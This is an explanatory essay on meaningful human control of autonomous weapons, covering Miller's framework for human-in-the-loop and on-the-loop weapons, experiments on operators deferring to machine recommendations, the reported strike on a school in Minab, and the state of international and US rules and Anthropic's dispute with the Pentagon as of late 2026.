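A commander who decides that the perimeter sentry cannot recognise a surrender can still use it if a person makes that judgement. The sentry could watch all night, pick out anyone who approaches and aim the gun, while an operator in a bunker looks at the picture and decides whether to shoot. This answers Miller's objection, because the operator can recognise innocence, but only if she really makes the decision.

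Governments and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", which Miller finds ambiguous. It can mean only that the human's control is effective. An operator who approves every target within a second has that kind of control, since the weapon would not fire without her. It can also mean that a morally responsible person uses the control to do what is right. Miller wants both. He requires morally responsible controllers (he rules out psychopaths), jobs and equipment that allow them to use moral judgement, and decisions that are morally correct as far as practically possible. Officials can do most about the jobs and equipment, by deciding how long the operator has to judge each target, what she can see and whether she may refuse.

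### When people approve each attack

For weapons with a human in the loop, Miller divides the work among an analyst, a commander and an operator. In one of his examples, enemy combatants are in a camouflaged vehicle somewhere in a large forest. Software searches the forest much faster than people could and proposes a target. The analyst uses new close-up pictures, which also show how the people behave, to judge whether they are enemy combatants. If the commander accepts this judgement, the operator locks the weapon onto the vehicle. The weapon then steers itself, which it does better than a person could if the vehicle tries to escape.

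The machine searches and steers, and people make the moral judgements between those two steps. Miller wants the analyst to reach an independent conclusion and not rely too much on the software. The commander may act on that conclusion but not dictate it. The operator ought not to carry out an unlawful attack, even under orders. Miller holds the analyst, commander and operator jointly responsible for the killing.

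However, the three may make only one judgement between them, because the operator relies on the commander, who relies on the analyst. If the analyst relies on the software, nobody has checked whether the people in the vehicle are combatants, even though all three have agreed to kill them. An army can reduce this risk by giving the analyst evidence that the software did not use. In another of Miller's examples, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, and a drone crew films him from several angles before deciding. An operator who sees only the sentry's picture, with a red box around a man and the label "combatant", has much less evidence.

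Approval can also go out of date. If a soldier raises his hands after the analyst has identified him but before the missile arrives, the analyst's judgement was right when made but no longer holds. This matters little at the trench, because the sentry's bullets arrive almost at once. If a drone flies for ten minutes after approval, someone must still be able to see the target and call off the attack.

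### When the machine fires unless someone stops it

Miller thinks an army should use a weapon that needs human approval wherever such a weapon can do the job. He accepts weapons with a human on the loop only where nothing else would work. With these weapons, people still decide beforehand what kind of target to attack, and a short delay before each attack gives someone a chance to override it. The operator must be able to shut the weapon down or take control of it. He describes three kinds of these weapons, which differ in how much the humans have time to do.

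| Situation | Miller's example | What people can do in the time | Judgement Miller requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time for every target | None | Consider each target and stop the attack | An informed, reasonably reliable moral judgement about each target |
| A mass attack | A squadron of manned aircraft attacks a warship, with no civilians present | Stop the whole defence before it begins or at any point during it | None about each separate attacker |
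| One attacker and almost no time | A suicide bomber or kamikaze pilot is about to devastate a city | Press the override, but without an informed judgement | An informed judgement about the attacker, which nobody has time to make |

Where people have enough time to judge every target, there seems to be little need for an on-the-loop weapon, which fires unless its operator stops it. It differs from a weapon that needs approval only when the operator does nothing. If she faints or her screen goes blank, the on-the-loop weapon shoots and the other does not. By Miller's own rule, an army should then choose the weapon that needs approval.

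In the mass attack, the commander makes the moral judgement in advance, by establishing that there are no civilians in the area and that anyone flying at the ship is probably attacking it. Nobody recognises anything about the individual pilots. This is reasonable in such a simple setting, though Miller points out that the machine could shoot down an ally's aircraft by mistake. It could also shoot down a pilot who had given up the attack.

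Miller calls the case of the lone attacker a more acute dilemma. Firing would probably harm civilians nearby, so someone ought to make an informed judgement first, but there isn't time. Miller also supposes that the machine has probably identified the wrong target. Let q be the probability that the machine is right, M the number of people who will die if a real attacker gets through, and K the number of civilians who will die if the weapon fires. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if qM is greater than K. If M is 10,000 and K is 20, that is true whenever q is above 0.002, or one in 500.

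Firing is harder to justify if q is 0.01, because the weapon would then fire at 99 false attackers for each real one, killing 1,980 civilians. That is still fewer than 10,000, but those civilians could fairly complain that the army had killed them over a string of false alarms. It is also unlikely that anyone would know q accurately for an attack that has never happened before. Miller says only that the right answer, if there is one, may vary by setting. He holds the commanders who decide to use the weapon responsible for the outcome, which seems right because the operator has no time to decide anything.

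Miller also assumes that users who shut the weapon down are no worse off than if they had never switched it on. But a captain who trusted the machine may have sailed closer to the enemy or brought fewer gunners. Shutting the weapon down halfway through a mass attack might get the ship sunk, and hardly any operator would do it.

### When nobody can stop it

Miller would prohibit lethal weapons with the human out of the loop, because they are inconsistent with meaningful human control. He finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon that nobody can override. A military reason for doing so is that an override needs a link to the weapon, and the enemy can jam a radio link. The Russian drones that investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia attack had no such link.

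In the April 2025 policy note, however, Miller writes that an autonomous weapon with a relatively small payload might well be morally justified against enemy combatants in a war of national survival, and suggests Ukraine's as an example. He also mentions a robot sentry armed only with the equivalent of small arms, and trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago, which is almost exactly the case of the sentry at the abandoned trench. The October article lists the same considerations but does not repeat that such a weapon might well be justified.

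It is unclear which weapons this concession covers. Miller makes it while arguing that a weapon's unpredictability does not by itself rule out human control, so he may mean only on-the-loop weapons. But in the same note he reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons that nobody can override. If the concession covers those too, the prohibition has at least one exception.

Miller's conditions limit the damage the weapon can do, by requiring a small payload, a short range and the absence of civilians, and make it more predictable, by preventing it from learning during a mission. They do not help it recognise that a wounded soldier in the trench is no longer liable to attack. If a weapon that cannot recognise this is acceptable in a desperate enough war, then the inability to recognise moral properties is a strong reason against using a weapon, but not always a decisive one.

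The sentry does not need the exception. It stays in one place, so engineers can connect it by a cable that the enemy can't jam, and program it to hold its fire if the cable is cut. The soldiers it guards would be in more danger until the cable was repaired. A drone flying far behind enemy lines has no similar solution, so armies will feel the most pressure to remove the human from the decision where a person has the least chance of seeing what is happening.

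### How readily people defer to a machine

Even with enough time and a good picture, an operator may simply agree with the machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people do this in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols showing whether enemies or civilians were there. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

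The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
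| Identifications correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, the people whom the robot contradicted did worse than if they had tossed a coin. When the robot agreed with them, they almost never changed their answer.

Making the robot less human hardly reduced its influence. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether a life-size humanoid stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second, participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of cases when a humanoid disagreed, and in 65.1 per cent when a plain machine with a camera displayed its disagreement in a text box. How intelligent they thought the robot was and how unsure they were of their own answer mattered more.

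The participants were not soldiers, and the task tested their memory of a symbol more than their moral judgement. Someone who can't remember a symbol has good reason to listen to anyone who might remember it. The participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. A trained operator might know the robot's record, but operators often don't find out who was in a building they helped destroy, so the experiment may be quite realistic in this respect.

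At the village road, the sentry wrongly flagged 294 people. Suppose an operator looking at the pictures by herself would recognise 270 of these people as civilians. If she accepted the sentry's classification in two-thirds of those cases, she would reject only 90 of its targets, and it would shoot the other 204 people with her approval. The real number of people shot would probably be lower, because participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

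Asking the operator to decide before she sees the machine's classification is not enough, because the participants did that and still deferred to it. A stricter rule would let the classification stop an attack but never start one. If the operator's first answer was "civilian", nobody could fire, whatever the machine indicated. This would save all 270 people in the example, but it would also spare any fighter whom the operator mistook for a farmer.

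Research has also found that wrong suggestions from software lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, even in high-risk work such as health care. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment by Sophie Nightingale and colleagues with real and computer-generated faces, which found that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it. Judging faces is very different from judging targets, but the officers who volunteer to work with targeting software probably think well of it, so an army should not assume that enthusiasm makes them good supervisors.

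### The school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the targeting system Maven, built by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

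Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

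Palantir may be right, but that would not show that the human check worked. If the data about the building were old, the software could have processed them correctly, and a careful analyst looking at the same data could still have approved the attack. Anyone who saw the children would have known it was wrong to bomb them, but an analyst who did not know they were there could not have recognised their innocence.

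If officers ignored warnings, somebody had noticed a problem but had no power to stop the strike, so better data would not have helped. An army would need a rule that any such warning halts an attack until a named officer has answered it. If the problem was over-reliance, people had the information and the authority but deferred to the machine's output. Holbrook's experiments make that plausible, but they cannot show that it happened in Minab.

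The speed of the campaign may have made all of this worse. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once and prepare targets weeks beforehand, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school, but it suggests that rechecking every target on the day would have been hard. The reports do not establish how much AI contributed to the deaths. If a human did make the final decision, the strike shows how little that can protect people when the human has the wrong information.

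### What the rules require in December 2026

No treaty requires a human to approve attacks. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few of them can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The conference asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

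The existing laws of war still apply, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes them, interprets them strictly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the rules on distinction and proportionality already presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must therefore ensure beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Limiting the weapon to one night at an abandoned trench might make this easier, but a commander still cannot know in advance that nobody there will try to surrender.

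The ICRC also wants new rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Other autonomous weapons would be restricted by type of target, place, duration and human supervision. The ban on unpredictable weapons does not depend on moral recognition, since a sentry that shot everyone who entered the trench, including the wounded, would be predictable.

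The case for banning weapons that target people depends partly on recognition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Its proposed ban covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This would forbid the sentry to choose its own human targets at either post, however few mistakes it made. The experts' draft text requires human judgement and control but contains no such ban. It also omits an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wants that rule restored because the status of other objects can change. For example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the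 afternoon.

ICRC (2022) gives both legal reasons and "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" for the ban on weapons that target people. The ethical considerations would apply even to a sentry that recognised every surrender. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in August the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". This ethical case resembles the philosophers' objections to being killed by a machine, and saving enough lives could outweigh it too.

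American policy is looser. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, and a commander's decision to switch a weapon on may be enough. It does require realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from this review, but only if they target equipment. A sentry robot that chose which people to shoot would therefore need the review.

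The presidents of the United States and China, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both governments keep to it, being "involved" is a weak requirement, because a commander who switches on the sentry and leaves it unsupervised overnight has arguably been involved in whatever it does.

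A software supplier may also try to set limits. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still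 stood in mid-November. These rulings concern who may restrict a model's use and do not settle whether the model could distinguish civilians from combatants.

| Rule, proposal or dispute | Status | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws of war, as the ICRC reads them | Binding | Human judgement about each situation, and accountability for it |
| ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons | Proposed | Predictability |
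| ICRC's ban on weapons that target people | Proposed | Moral objections, and the danger to people who are protected |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Defense Department policy | Human judgement at a level the department considers appropriate, and reliability |
| US–China understanding | Reported but unwritten | Human involvement, with no reported reason |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | In the courts | Who may restrict the use of a model |

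None of the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would clearly have prevented the strike on Minab. The ICRC's position paper does not cover software that only helps people choose targets, as both Maven and Lavender reportedly did. An army could obey even the strictest proposed ban and still have officers approve each of a machine's targets after 20 seconds. To find out whether those officers are making the moral judgement, an inspector would have to look at how often they reject a target, what evidence they have besides the machine's recommendation, and what happens to those who refuse.
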